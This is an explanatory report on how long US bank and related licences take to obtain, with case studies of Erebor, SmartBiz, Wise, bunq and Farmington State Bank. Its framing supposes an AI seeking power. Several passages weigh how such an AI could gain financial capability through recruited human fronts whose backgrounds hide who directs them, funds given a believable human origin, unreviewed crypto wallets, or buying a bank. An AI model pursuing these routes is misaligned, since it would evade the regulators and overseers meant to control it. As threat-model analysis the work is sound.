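# Licences in banking, telecoms, biotech, aviation and nuclear power: how long approval takes and whether it would slow an AI seeking power

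## What licences control and how their delays are measured

A licence is a permission that a government body must give before a person or company may lawfully do something. Permits, certificates, charters, registrations and product approvals are all licences in this sense. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies act, defines "license" just as broadly, to include any "other form of permission". A person or company needs a licence to found or buy a bank, use most of the radio spectrum, launch satellites, sell a new drug, keep certain dangerous pathogens, fly passengers or cargo for hire, or run a large power plant beside a data centre. The wait for an answer ranges from weeks to years, and part of it depends on how fast officials work, whatever the applicant does.

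### Why states ask people to get permission first

Biber and Ruhl's *The Permit Power Revisited* (2016) places permits on a spectrum between activities that a statute exempts and activities that it bans outright. Permits come in two main designs. Under a general permit, a whole class of activity is "permitted until prohibited", so anyone who fits the class may go ahead, sometimes after sending a notice. Under a specific permit, the activity is "prohibited until permitted", so an applicant must file papers and wait for the agency to study and approve that one proposal. Only specific permits cause long delays. Biber and Ruhl recommend them where the risk of harm is high and one instance of the activity differs a lot from the next, which is roughly the case for new banks, new drugs and reactors.

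A state could instead let people act and leave the injured to sue. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, found that the choice between regulation and lawsuits depends on four things: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do, whether anyone would actually sue it, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits can fail when a laboratory lets a pathogen escape, for example, because it could not pay for an epidemic and the victims might never trace the infection back to it. Shavell was writing about safety regulation in general, but licensing is one form of it and is most useful in such cases.

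Unlike an ordinary safety rule, a permit requires applicants to tell the agency who they are, what they are doing and where, so inspectors know where to go. The agency can also fit the terms to each applicant. But permits create a barrier to entry, as Biber and Ruhl point out. Much of the expense of forms, lawyers and data is fixed, so it burdens small newcomers more, while a firm that already holds a permit has gathered most of the information and learned how the process works. That advantage is one reason why a company can be worth buying for its licence alone.

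### The stages of an application

American bank applications show the stages of approval clearly because two regulators publish nearly every step. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits. A new national bank that wants to offer insured accounts needs approval from both.

According to the *Comptroller's Licensing Manual* (2021), the OCC normally requires a meeting with the organisers before they file. It expects all of them to attend and wants to know before the meeting who the chief executive will be. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *FDIC Announces New Deposit Insurance Application Process* that applicants can send the FDIC a draft before filing and get informal comments within 60 days.

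Next the organisers file, and staff check whether the application is complete. The OCC will not accept an application that does not name a chief executive. In June 2026 the agency reminded applicants, in its *Filing Decision Process* (2026), that it returns a materially deficient filing before doing any meaningful work on it, and that it may return one later if the applicant's answers to its questions are inadequate. The check matters for timing because a regulator's *review clock*, the time it has by law or by its own target to decide, usually starts only when it judges the application complete.

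The organisers then announce the application in a local newspaper. People generally have 30 days from publication to send written comments, and they may also ask the OCC for more time, a meeting or a public hearing. During the review, staff check the backgrounds of the people involved and usually run a field investigation, in which examiners interview the organisers, officers and main shareholders and may talk to local officials and competing banks.

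The OCC then tries to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application. It can approve, approve with conditions or deny, though denials seem to be rare in banking. The FDIC (2026) lists 16 deposit insurance applications for the year to 30 April 2026, of which it approved 14 and denied none. The applicants withdrew the other two. Weak proposals probably drop out earlier, in the talks or at the completeness check, or never reach the regulator.

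Applicants who succeed at this point normally receive a *conditional approval*, which means they must meet listed conditions before they can operate. The OCC calls this preliminary approval. It lets the organisers hire staff, write policies and test their computer systems, but it lapses if they have not raised the capital within 12 months or opened within 18, unless the OCC grants more time. OCC staff examine the bank before it opens, and the bank can do business only once the OCC grants final approval by issuing the charter.

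### How 120 days can turn into a year

The FDIC's goal for deciding a deposit insurance application is also 120 days. The agency publishes how long its reviews have taken, measured from two starting points.

| Twelve months to | Approved | Days from first receipt: average (median) | Days from a substantially complete application: average (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | 11 | 355 (259) | 176 (119) |
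| 30 April 2026 | 14 | 309 (195) | 136 (110) |

On the second measure, the typical applicant got an answer on time, since both medians are under 120 days. The FDIC's goal uses this measure, which generally starts when the agency has a substantially complete filing. Counting from the first submission instead, the FDIC (2026) reported an average of 355 days in the year to January. The difference between the two averages is the time before an application counted as complete, about 175 days in both periods.

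Both periods include few cases, and they overlap by nine months. A few very slow cases raise the averages, so the medians from first receipt (roughly six and a half and eight and a half months) are a better guide for an ordinary applicant. Not every regulator prolongs its reviews. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported in *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months* that the OCC says it decided many charter applications in that period within 120 days of receipt.

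A regulator's decision does not always allow the applicant to start operating. The OCC gave the start-up VALT conditional approval 120 days after it filed, according to American Banker's *De novo VALT bank gets swift charter approval*, but VALT still needed further approvals before it could fully launch.

Under the FDIC's *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), a qualifying applicant now gets a "contingent authorization" within 120 days of the FDIC receiving the application, and an approval within the following 12 months. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) adds that the 120 days assume a substantially complete filing and full answers to any questions, and that contingent authorization is not final approval. An applicant who also used the 60 days of informal comment could therefore wait 60 + 120 + 365 days, about a year and a half, even if nobody missed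 a deadline. The 365 days are an upper limit, and well-prepared organisers may need much less. The new procedure covers applications received after 15 August 2026, so the first 120-day periods will not end until mid-December.

### What to ask of each licence

Advertised approval times start and end at different points, so the figure to compare is the *time to operation*, the number of days from filing the application to lawfully doing the activity. It includes the completeness check and the months spent meeting conditions. It excludes the talks and drafting before filing, which applicants seldom date in public, so if anything it understates the full delay.

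Approval time means little unless we know what people can't lawfully do without the licence, and whether they could get much the same result by an unlicensed route. A bank charter, for example, controls the business of banking, but a company without one can still hold money in someone else's bank.

An applicant may be able to avoid the wait for a new licence by buying a company that already holds one, or by buying the licence itself where the law allows. Regulators check the buyer in a *change-of-control review*, which can be much shorter than the original review. In the year to April, the FDIC took an average of 164 days from first receipt to process change-of-control filings, compared with 309 days for deposit insurance filings.

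Many licences also depend on named people. For a new national bank, the OCC normally asks every organiser, director, executive officer and main shareholder for a biographical and financial report, fingerprints and consent to a background check. It can waive parts of this, but it then decides whether to object to each person in the proposed role. An applicant must have people to put forward and can get through this step with willing people who have clean records, but the check may not reveal whose wishes they are carrying out.

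The consequences of going ahead without a licence depend on who checks for it. A licence is *enforced by supply* when banks, suppliers or networks must see it before they will deal, so anyone without it cannot get what they provide. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman 1986) described private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) found that American regulators give that job to the largest firms. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, expects drug companies to make sure that their suppliers and outside laboratories follow its rules. Such a firm's main threat is to stop doing business with a partner, which can ruin a smaller one. Enforcement by supply depends on the supplier's willingness to lose a sale. An auditor whom the client pays has less power, because the client can switch to another auditor.

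A licence is *enforced by penalty* when the activity is physically possible without it. A radio transmitter, for example, works whether or not anyone has licensed it. The operator can go ahead, and the state punishes the breach afterwards if it finds out. Sometimes the state does not punish it. Biber and Ruhl mention surface coal miners who started work without a Clean Water Act permit, in some cases perhaps not knowing they needed one, and received it afterwards. A licence of this kind does very little to delay a party that does not fear fines or expects to be beyond reach by the time they arrive.

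### Why review time bears on AI

Some licensed activities are also *takeover-relevant capabilities*, meaning things that would materially help an AI, or people acting for it, to override human control. These include moving money, communicating, producing biological material, moving things by air and powering computers. In the debate about how quickly an AI could gain power, some writers expect slow institutions to set the pace once thinking is abundant. Software that thinks fast and runs in many copies could draft a bank application in an afternoon, but the public comment period would still last 30 days and examiners would still interview the organisers one conversation at a time. However, an AI seeking power might not apply for a licence, and any delay would then depend on whether the licence is enforced by restricting supply or by punishing violations.

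For an applicant who does apply, the arithmetic is short. Let R be the time the regulator spends on its review, W the time that all the other work takes at human speed, and s the factor by which AI speeds up that other work. If the work and the review follow one another, the total time is

$$T = R + \frac{W}{s}$$

Without AI the total would have been R + W, so the gain is (R + W) divided by (R + W/s). As s grows, W/s approaches zero and R stays the same, so the gain can never exceed (R + W)/R. Computer scientists call this result Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it must run in sequence.

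A project might take 12 months, 4 of them spent in review. If AI does the other 8 months of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.08 months and the whole project takes 4.08 months, which is about 2.9 times faster. If AI did the work a million times faster, the project would still be only about 3 times faster.

In the year to April, applications to the FDIC took an average of 309 days from filing to decision, with 173 days before the application was complete and 136 after. If the first period was all the applicant's own work and the second was all review, a perfect applicant could cut the total to 136 days, making the process about 2.3 times as fast. This split is crude, because the FDIC presumably spent some of the 173 days reading the application and some of the 136 waiting for the applicant's replies.

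In the formula, a flawless application may shorten R and an unusual one may lengthen it, and regulators can use AI too. The value of s will differ from task to task, because hiring a management team or pouring concrete will not go 100 times faster just because the planning does. The ratio also may not be the right measure, since whether four months is a long time depends on whether people are watching for trouble and can act within weeks.

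An AI that runs in many copies could also file for several licences at once. If three reviews take 4, 6 and 9 months, filing one after another takes 19 months and filing all three together takes 9. The total wait can't be shorter than the longest review, and filing together saves less time when one licence is a precondition for another. An applicant also can't always seek approval for the same project by two routes at once. When one group files substantially similar applications for a state charter and a federal one, the OCC generally treats the federal application as abandoned.

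## Founding a bank: Erebor's eight months

A company can lend its own money, keep cash in an account and move payments for customers without being a bank. But without a bank charter, it cannot take FDIC-insured deposits, and it generally cannot hold an account at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Insurance matters because savers will leave money with a bank they have never heard of if they know the government will repay them, normally up to $250,000, and the bank can lend most of that money out. The Federal Reserve account, called a master account, matters because banks settle dollar payments by moving balances between such accounts. A firm without one must send its dollars through a bank that has one, and can no longer do so if that bank drops it as a customer.

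Some charters give only part of this. A national trust bank may hold and manage assets for clients but may not take deposits or lend, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Ripple wins final OCC approval for national trust bank*. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed a general pause on master accounts for uninsured trust banks, according to The Paypers' *Wise to refile US charter bid after OCC denial*. The trust charter is also being challenged in court. The OCC opened it in March 2026 to companies that neither manage assets for others as fiduciaries nor take deposits, pay cheques or lend, and an association of community banks sued in October, according to The Legal 500's *Community Banks File Suit Against OCC Over Bank Charters To Crypto Entities* (2026). Founders who want both insured deposits and a master account are better off applying for a full-service bank charter, as Erebor's founders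 did.

### From filing to opening

A new national bank of this kind needs a charter from the OCC, deposit insurance from the FDIC and admission to the Federal Reserve System, which involves buying stock in a regional Reserve Bank. Erebor's organisers planned not to have a holding company, which would also have needed the Federal Reserve's approval.

Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the defence company Anduril, launched Erebor to serve technology firms and the wealthy people who work for them or invest in them. He hoped to fill the gap that Silicon Valley Bank left when it collapsed in 2023, according to Reuters' *Palmer Luckey-backed Erebor receives US national banking charter, WSJ reports*. Erebor Bank's application (2025) included a business plan, financial projections and nine draft policies on subjects such as lending, liquidity and money laundering. The organisers told the OCC that they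 would apply to the FDIC and the Federal Reserve only after the OCC gave conditional approval.

| Step | Date | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers file with the OCC | 11 June 2025 | 0 |
| OCC grants conditional approval | 15 October 2025 | 126 |
| FDIC approves deposit insurance | 16 December 2025 | 188 |
| Press reports the final charter | 6 February 2026 | 240 |
| Bank opens | 8 February 2026 | 242 |

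The last two dates are a Friday and a Sunday. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on Friday, the head of the OCC confirmed it on Saturday, and the bank opened on Sunday with $635 million in capital, according to the trade news site Banking Dive. Erebor therefore took 242 days to start operating, three days short of eight months.

The OCC took 126 days but probably met its 120-day target, because it counts from the date an application is complete. The organisers' filing of 11 June lacked the biographical reports on directors, officers and main shareholders, which they promised to send as soon as practicable. Under the rules that the OCC restated a year later, it might now return such an application immediately.

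If the organisers applied when they had planned to, the FDIC took at most 62 days. The median for applications it approved in the year to April 2026, presumably including Erebor's, was 195 days from first receipt. The organisers may have shown the FDIC a draft earlier. The OCC had also just examined much of what the FDIC must consider before it insures a bank. The FDIC weighs seven factors, including the bank's capital, its earnings prospects and the character and fitness of its managers.

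The bank opened on 8 February, 54 days after the FDIC's decision, and the organisers must have begun some of the finishing work before that decision. The OCC's conditional approval letter, *Application to Charter Erebor Bank, National Association, Columbus, Ohio (Proposed)* (2025), required them to write at least 60 days before opening to confirm that they had met every condition and to request the pre-opening examination. They therefore had to write by 10 December, six days before the FDIC decided, unless the OCC waived the deadline. They also had to hire an outside auditor, insure the bank against fraud by its own staff, adopt their policies and describe the final computer systems. The FDIC wanted independent evidence that the core processing software, which the bank had built itself, worked.

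These rules give a rough minimum for R, the part of the wait that an applicant can't speed up. The public gets 30 days to comment and the OCC asks for 60 days' notice of opening, so the process would take about 90 days even if the applicant and the regulators did everything else instantly. Erebor took 242 days. It could have saved more time by filing with both agencies at once than by writing faster. If the FDIC's 62 days had run alongside the OCC's 126, the total would have been about 180.

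### What the money had to look like

Erebor applied with almost no capital. The OCC's letter lists the bank's initial paid-in capital as $100, representing services from the founders. The organisers promised a binding commitment for the rest of the capital within 30 days of the conditional approval, or within five days of closing their fundraising round. Investors could therefore wait for the regulator's decision before committing.

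The OCC and the FDIC both required a Tier 1 leverage ratio of at least 12% for the first three years. This ratio is the bank's core capital, mostly shareholders' money and retained profit, divided by its average total assets. At 12%, $635 million of capital can support at most about $5.3 billion of assets. At 9%, the level at which Erebor would have counted as well capitalised, it could support $7.1 billion. Stenlund (2026), in *Entreprenörens nischbank går som tåget*, a report for the Swedish business site Realtid, noted that Erebor had passed $1 billion in loans less than 18 months after applying.

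A bank can start much smaller. The founder of VALT, the Idaho start-up, told American Banker that it has to open with $25 million and keep a 9% ratio. VALT's organisers applied in November 2025, and in March 2026 they still had to obtain deposit insurance and Federal Reserve membership, complete audits and set up money-laundering controls.

### How unusual Erebor was

Erebor's speed at the OCC was ordinary for the period. VALT's 120 days were slightly quicker, and another digital bank applied in September 2025 and got conditional approval on 29 January 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's notice *OCC conditionally approves charter for digital-focused bank* (2026). Critics have wondered whether Luckey's reported ties to people near President Trump got Erebor a faster answer, as Stenlund reports. The similar times for other banks count against special treatment up to conditional approval,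 but they can't rule it out at the later stages, where Erebor was far ahead of everyone else. It opened 116 days after conditional approval. The crypto company Ripple applied for a trust bank in July 2025 and got conditional approval in December, but its final approval came only in late October 2026, and it had not named an opening date then, according to Crypto Valley Journal. Ripple's process took about twice as long overall, even though its charter is the narrower kind, without deposits or loans.

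The regulators' attitude has changed a good deal. The OCC (2026) received 40 applications for new charters in the 18 months to August, counting trust banks, compared with an average of fewer than four a year from 2011 to 2014. In some years it received none. But few of the recent applicants have opened. Erebor was the first full-service national bank to open in five years, and the only one the OCC could point to in August. Nola Bank in New Orleans, which opened in September, was only the seventh new bank of 2026, counting state-chartered banks (Reosti, 2026, *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens*).

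The FDIC's procedure of August 2026, with its 120-day first stage, should help applicants who would otherwise wait as Erebor did. The FDIC expects most to be able to file with it and the chartering agency at the same time. But Chorazak, Freas and colleagues at Skadden, the law firm that filed Erebor's application, point out in *Bank Charter Update* that applicants must do more of the work before filing to meet the timetable. They need qualified managers and directors, credible projections and a detailed account of their operations on the day they file. The measured time to operation may therefore fall while founders spend just as long recruiting a chief executive, because the count excludes recruiting.

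### Two refusals and a returned application

When a charter application is insufficient, regulators almost always tell the applicant privately so that it can withdraw without embarrassment, according to S&P Global. For this reason, Alt's *Chasing Charters* (2024), an article for the consultancy Klaros, warns against trusting the zeros in the OCC's column of denials. The OCC received nine charter applications in its 2023 fiscal year and denied none, but the Dutch online bank bunq withdrew its application in January 2024 after waiting 301 days.

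In June 2026 the OCC said it planned to publish every denial, and it soon had two to publish.

| Applicant | Charter sought | Applied | Latest known outcome | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erebor | Full-service | June 2025 | Opened February 2026 | 8 months |
| Wise | Trust | June 2025 | Denied July 2026 | 13 months |
| Ripple | Trust | July 2025 | Final approval October 2026 | 15 months |
| VALT | Full-service | November 2025 | Conditional approval March 2026 | 4 months |
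| bunq | Full-service | January 2026 | Denied August 2026 | 7 months |

Wise, a British payments company, applied in the same month as Erebor. Less than a month later, its American subsidiary accepted a consent order and a $4.2 million penalty from several state regulators over its money-laundering controls. The subsidiary had been slow to report suspicious transactions and to fix faults that examiners had already found. In *Corporate Decision #1381* (2026), the OCC wrote that such orders do not decide an application by themselves. But it cited Wise's record of failing to meet the money-laundering rules for payment companies, because the proposed trust bank would rely on the wider group's controls and would face stricter rules. The OCC also found that the proposed managers and directors lacked the competence to handle these risks and had too little experience of fiduciary work.

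Wise itself puts more weight on the Federal Reserve. The Paypers reported that Wise's plan relied on a master account and that the proposed pause for trust banks made the plan unworkable. Both explanations can be true. Wise says it has since strengthened its controls and will apply again.

bunq failed on its people and its money. It already runs a licensed bank in the Netherlands, which started commercial operations in 2015, but the OCC's *Corporate Decision #1384* (2026) treated that experience as a poor guide to the American market. Unsecured credit cards would have been the new bank's main lending product, and nobody among the proposed managers and directors had experience with them. The proposed chief executive meant to work part-time and to spend most of the year outside the United States.

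bunq's account of its funding was harder to excuse. The organisers first offered $50 million from the founder's personal holdings, then indicated that the money would come from a dividend paid by the Dutch bank, and later raised the sum to $58.3 million without explaining the change. After several written questions and interviews, the OCC still could not tell how they would fund the bank. It took an unfavourable view of the managers' character and fitness, citing inconsistencies in what they had told it. In Reuters' *US regulator rejects Dutch fintech Bunq's application for national bank charter*, a bunq spokesperson gave a milder explanation, that the regulator wanted a plan more specific to the American market.

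The OCC did not refuse either company for foreign ownership alone. In January 2026 it conditionally approved a foreign-controlled digital consumer bank, on condition that the bank open with at least $504 million, according to *The OCC Only Explains Itself When It Says No*, an article by SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software. SEON fairly complains that the OCC gives reasons when it refuses and hardly any when it approves. The two denial letters therefore show which faults were serious enough for refusal, but not how good an application has to be.

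The OCC can also return an application without deciding on it, as it did on 17 July 2026 with the trust bank application of the crypto company Zerohash. The company planned to file again by the end of August (Lucy 2026, *Zerohash charter application returned in first for OCC*). Applicants can refile after a denial too, but the wait starts again.

### An applicant with nobody to put forward

An AI with no human accomplices could not apply, because the OCC defines an organising group as five or more natural persons, acting on their own behalf or representing a holding company that sponsors the bank. Erebor had five organisers, the minimum. The OCC reviewed eleven named people in all, including Erebor's other directors and officers, and objected to none.

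Erebor still needs people after the approval. For three years it must get the OCC's agreement before it appoints any director or senior executive, including its head of information security and its anti-money-laundering compliance officer. Anyone who subscribed to 10% or more of the first share offering had to submit a biographical and financial report before buying. The bank must also give 60 days' notice of any significant change to its business plan and wait for the OCC to agree. An AI that founded a bank for one purpose and then tried to use it for another would have to explain the change to the OCC in advance or break a condition that the OCC can enforce.

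The AI, or the people working for it, could recruit experienced bankers. The written application would be easy, and an AI could coach the recruits. But examiners also question people, and Katten, a law firm, tells applicants to expect field investigations that include interviews with employees. The organisers must show that they understand the plan themselves. The source of the money would be the hardest to explain. bunq could not satisfy the OCC on this even though a real bank and a known owner were behind its application, and an AI's funds would need a believable human origin.

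Competent recruits with plausible investors would still have a decent chance, since the background checks may not reveal whose instructions they follow. The rules on identity also leave some discretion. Erebor's organisers asked the OCC to excuse one proposed director from the biographical report and one proposed executive from the background check. The OCC's approval granted waivers of the rules on where directors must live but did not mention these requests.

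Human-led companies built around AI are already applying for bank charters. Catena Labs, which says it is building an "AI-native financial institution", filed for a trust bank charter on 18 May 2026, according to National Mortgage News' *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026*. Its founder, Sean Neville, also co-founded the stablecoin company Circle.

### Moving money without a charter

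Wise is probably the best evidence of how much a company can do without being an American bank. It lost its bid for a charter and carried on as before. It holds money-transmitter licences in 48 states and four territories, which let it take money from one customer and pay it to another, and it uses banks' accounts to move the dollars. Worldwide, it served about 19 million people and businesses in its 2026 fiscal year and moved more than $240 billion across borders, according to The Paypers.

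Each state issues its own money-transmitter licence. Many states have adopted at least part of a model law that state regulators drafted together. Under that law, the regulator has 120 days from a complete application to decide, though it can extend the period for good cause. If it doesn't decide in time, the application is approved. An applicant can file in many states at once, so the total wait depends on the slowest state. States check owners and managers here too. The licence is required for moving other people's money, so someone who only wants to pay their own bills doesn't need one.

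Issuing a stablecoin, a digital token that the issuer promises to redeem for a dollar, requires permission but not a bank charter. Ripple did not have to wait for its federal charter to launch its stablecoin, which has been on sale since December 2024, because a trust company under New York's financial regulator issues it. About $2.5 billion of it is in circulation. The GENIUS Act of 2025 created a federal licence for issuers. If the regulator does not decide on a substantially complete application within 120 days, the law treats it as approved. Katten reads the Wise denial as a sign that the OCC will expect more of stablecoin applicants too. The rules are unfinished. Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*, a bulletin from the law firm DLA Piper, still described the Federal Reserve's framework for issuers as a proposal in late November. People who only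 hold or spend stablecoins need no licence.

A company can also offer banking services through a partner bank, which holds the deposits or issues the cards while the company deals with customers under its own brand. Erebor planned to issue credit cards this way. No regulator has to approve the company in advance, so the wait is however long the bank takes to check it and agree a contract. An ordinary business account can open within days. Enforcement by supply is strongest here, because a bank that dislikes what it sees can close the account. However, Hare and colleagues report that the OCC has found fault with nine large national banks for improperly refusing or dropping customers. They also report that the US Treasury's financial crime unit has stopped requiring American companies to report who really owns them. That makes a front company a little easier to hide, though a bank will still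 ask who is behind the account.

Anyone, or any program, can set up a cryptocurrency wallet that they control by generating a secret key, which takes less than a second. The wallet can receive and send funds straight away. This is the one route with no review, no named person and no supplier who can refuse. The funds are harder to use in the ordinary economy, because exchanges that turn coins into dollars check identities, many sellers do not take coins, and stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at an address they distrust.

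Without a charter, a group therefore can't raise insured deposits from the public and lend them out, or settle dollars at the Federal Reserve without another bank's consent. A charter alone does not guarantee the second power. Owning, sending and trading money, and lending one's own, need no bank charter, and these would help an AI most if it wanted to buy computing power or pay people. Deposits would help it less. At a 12% leverage ratio, a bank can hold about eight dollars of assets for each dollar of capital, but a group that can put up Erebor's $635 million already has a great deal to spend, and it would have to lend within a plan the OCC had approved. A master account at the Federal Reserve would help it more than deposits, because a partner bank couldn't cut it off. In exchange, it would have examiners inside the company and a regulator vetting each new director, which Wise's ordinary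 customers never face. Buying an existing bank would avoid the founding stage, but the buyer would still have to pass a change-of-control review.

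## Buying a bank: SmartBiz and Farmington State Bank

A buyer of an existing bank gets its charter, insured deposits, staff and payment connections on the day the deal closes. Without further checks, anyone with enough money could buy a small bank and turn it into something else, avoiding the wait to open a new one. American regulators therefore examine the buyer, the company that will own the bank and, if the buyer wants to change the business, the new plan. SmartBiz, a lending company, went through all these reviews and took twice as long to buy a bank as Erebor's founders took to open one. The new owner of Farmington State Bank also passed the reviews, but the bank then broke a promise that regulators had required for approval.

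### The approvals a buyer needs

Under the Change in Bank Control Act, anyone who wants control of an insured bank must notify its federal regulator in writing. The regulator has 60 days to object. It can add 30 days at its own discretion and, in certain circumstances, two further periods of up to 45 days each, for a maximum of 180 days, according to the FDIC's *Regulations Implementing the Change in Bank Control Act* (2024). The review period starts only once the notice is substantially complete, but the buyer may then go ahead if the regulator has not acted in time. A founder cannot do this at the OCC, where the 120 days are only a target.

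The regulator can refuse if the purchase would harm competition or the deposit insurance fund, or if the buyer's finances could endanger the bank. It can also refuse if the buyer withholds information, or if the buyer or the proposed managers lack competence, experience or integrity.

Anyone who can vote 25% or more of any class of a bank's voting shares counts as controlling the bank, and so does anyone who can direct its management or policies by other means. That second kind of control is hard to see from outside, so regulators presume it once an investor reaches 10%, if the bank's shares are registered for public trading or nobody else holds a bigger stake. The investor can rebut the presumption, usually by making passivity commitments, which are promises not to seek a board seat, influence policy or buy more shares. An investor below 10% normally files nothing.

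People who act together count as one buyer, so five friends with 9% each would have to give notice if they had agreed to vote as a block. A regulator could enforce this only if it found out about the agreement.

A company that takes control of a bank usually also needs the Federal Reserve's approval to become a bank holding company. The Fed then continues to supervise the company and generally limits the whole group to banking and closely related business, so a software firm with many other products could not simply add a bank. Owners of industrial loan companies, a special kind of state-chartered bank, are exempt from the holding company rules, but they still have to notify the bank's regulator before they buy.

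A buyer who wants a national bank to take up a quite different business must also ask the OCC to approve a substantial change in the bank's assets. The requirement is aimed at charter stripping, in which an investor buys a small bank for its charter and replaces the business. Industry experts told Sagalow (2023), who reported on Farmington's closure for S&P Global, that the targets typically have less than $100 million in assets.

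### SmartBiz's sixteen months

SmartBiz Loans, a San Francisco company, runs an online platform that arranges loans for small businesses. It first considered founding a bank, then decided to buy one. Its chief executive, Evan Singer, told Banking Dive that the company looked at "hundreds" of lenders. It wanted one that already made loans backed by the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, was under no enforcement order, and had managers who would stay. It chose CenTrust Bank, which had 30 employees and a single branch in Northbrook, Illinois.

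The OCC (2023) logged the application on 27 October 2023. SmartBiz applied to the Federal Reserve in February 2024. The Federal Reserve's *Formations of, Acquisitions by, and Mergers of Bank Holding Companies* (2024) announced that application, and the public could comment on it for about a month from mid-March. The OCC approved the change of business on 18 February 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2025) approved the holding company a week later. The deal closed on 14 March 2025, 504 days after the first filing.

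Erebor needed 242 days, so buying a bank was slower in this case. The whole difference came from the OCC's review, which took 480 days for SmartBiz's plans and 126 for Erebor's.

One explanation is that the OCC reviewed the buyer much as it reviews a founder. SmartBiz planned to take CenTrust's lending and deposit-taking nationwide and to offer its own loan software to partner banks. *Conditional Approval #1333* (OCC, 2025) lists the factors the agency considered, including tests it applies to new charters, such as whether the directors know banking law and whether the bank can expect to make a profit. The OCC (2025) said it had applied the same standards as it does to all new entrants. Singer also said the company had worked regulators' feedback into its final business plan, so some of the 480 days went on revising it.

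The change of government probably matters at least as much. The OCC approved the application 29 days after President Trump returned to office, after holding it for almost fifteen months under President Biden. Singer was not sure whether the new administration played a part. But no financial technology company won a new charter under Biden, according to American Banker's *Why fintechs have been buying up banks*, and the OCC had not approved a purchase like SmartBiz's since 2021. A fairer comparison would pair SmartBiz with a founder who applied at the same time. The nearest is bunq, which gave up its first attempt, whereas SmartBiz ended up with a bank.

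The FDIC's averages also suggest that buying a bank is usually quicker, since a change of control took about half as long to approve as deposit insurance. Many of the buyers presumably planned to leave the bank much as it was, which avoids most of what delayed SmartBiz.

After approval, a buyer can start business sooner than a new bank can. SmartBiz closed its deal 24 days after the OCC's approval and 17 days after the Federal Reserve's, while Erebor, a new bank, opened 116 days after its conditional approval. Michele Alt, whose firm Klaros advised SmartBiz, told American Banker that regulators scrutinise an acquisition at least as much as a new bank and that the two routes differ only after approval. A buyer can be in business the same day. Buying saves time that AI could not, because CenTrust already had examined systems and trained staff, and SmartBiz did not have to give the 60 days'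 notice of opening that Erebor did.

The 504 days don't include the search for a bank. SmartBiz began considering a charter about three years before the deal closed, and Singer said that finding the right bank "took a while". An AI could screen every small bank in the country in an afternoon, but it would still need one whose owners wanted to sell.

### What SmartBiz agreed to

SmartBiz did not disclose the price. Other financial technology companies have paid $22.3 million for Golden Pacific Bancorp and $185 million for Radius Bank, so a small bank can cost less than the $25 million in capital that the start-up VALT needs to open.

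The conditions resemble Erebor's but are slightly looser. For three years the bank must keep a Tier 1 leverage ratio of at least 11%, compared with 12% for Erebor. SmartBiz had to put $6 million into the bank immediately after the deal closed. At 11%, that money alone supports about $55 million of assets, so substantial growth will take more capital or retained profit. The bank must stay within the limits on loan concentrations in its business plan. Like Erebor, it must clear any significant change to that plan with the OCC for three years, but it needs the OCC's consent to each new director or executive officer for only two years.

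The law firm McGuireWoods describes the tradeoff in *Fintech Company's Merger for National Bank Charter Offers Advantages, Increased Scrutiny*. The buyer gains cheap deposits and no longer depends on partner banks, but its products may be delayed while the OCC reviews them. SmartBiz could accept this because it wanted to do openly what it had described. The OCC can enforce all of these conditions if it learns of a breach.

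### Farmington: three sets of promises

Farmington State Bank opened in 1887 in rural Washington State, near the Idaho border. It had a state charter, so the state and the FDIC supervised it, while the Federal Reserve supervised its parent company. At the end of 2021 it had only $18 million in assets.

The buyer was FBH Corporation, a shell company registered in Maryland. Its president and main shareholder, Jean Chalopin, was also the largest shareholder of Deltec, a Bahamian bank best known for serving the stablecoin company Tether. The purchase looked odd from the start, and the regulators seem to have agreed, because they asked for promises at every stage. *Federal Reserve and Washington DFI Execute Enforcement Action with Moonstone Bank*, by bankregblog, gives the fullest account and works through the later enforcement order.

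Washington State's regulator set its terms for the purchase in May 2020. For three years the bank needed written approval for any change in its senior managers, business plan or digital operations. It also had to keep serving its existing customers and maintain a leverage ratio of at least 9%. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco approved FBH as a holding company in September 2020, on condition that FBH give 30 days' notice of any change to its business plan. Chalopin had to send financial information about his Bahamian bank every year, and neither he nor his family could borrow from Farmington.

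In June 2021 the San Francisco Fed admitted Farmington to the Federal Reserve System. When a state-chartered bank joins, the Federal Reserve replaces the FDIC as its federal supervisor. Farmington made its strictest promises to get this approval. It could not make any change to its business plan without first consulting the Federal Reserve, and it needed prior approval to pursue digital assets or offer the public a digital banking app.

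| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | San Francisco Fed approves FBH as a holding company |
| June 2021 | Farmington joins the Federal Reserve System, which replaces the FDIC as its supervisor |
| March 2022 | Alameda invests $11.5 million |
| October 2022 | The bank announces a stablecoin partnership |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses |
| January 2023 | Federal government seizes nearly $50 million; the bank says it will leave crypto |
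| May 2023 | The bank agrees to sell its loans and deposits |
| August 2023 | Regulators announce their order; the sale closes |

### What the reviews missed

By 2022 Farmington was operating as Moonstone Bank. That March, Alameda Research invested $11.5 million in the bank's holding company. Alameda was the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Alameda's stated stake was 9.9%, just under the 10% at which regulators may presume that an investor has control.

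*Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* points out that this price valued the bank at $115 million, when it had $6 million in equity. A buyer paying 19 times book value for a tiny rural bank presumably wants it for something other than its existing business, but regulators do not check the price of a stake that needs no notice. Alameda may even have been able to buy more than 10% without triggering the presumption, which applies to a private company only when no one else holds a larger stake, because Chalopin was FBH's main shareholder. It could still have needed to file if it had real power over the bank's policies. bankregblog lists as an open question whether the parties were right that the investment required no application.

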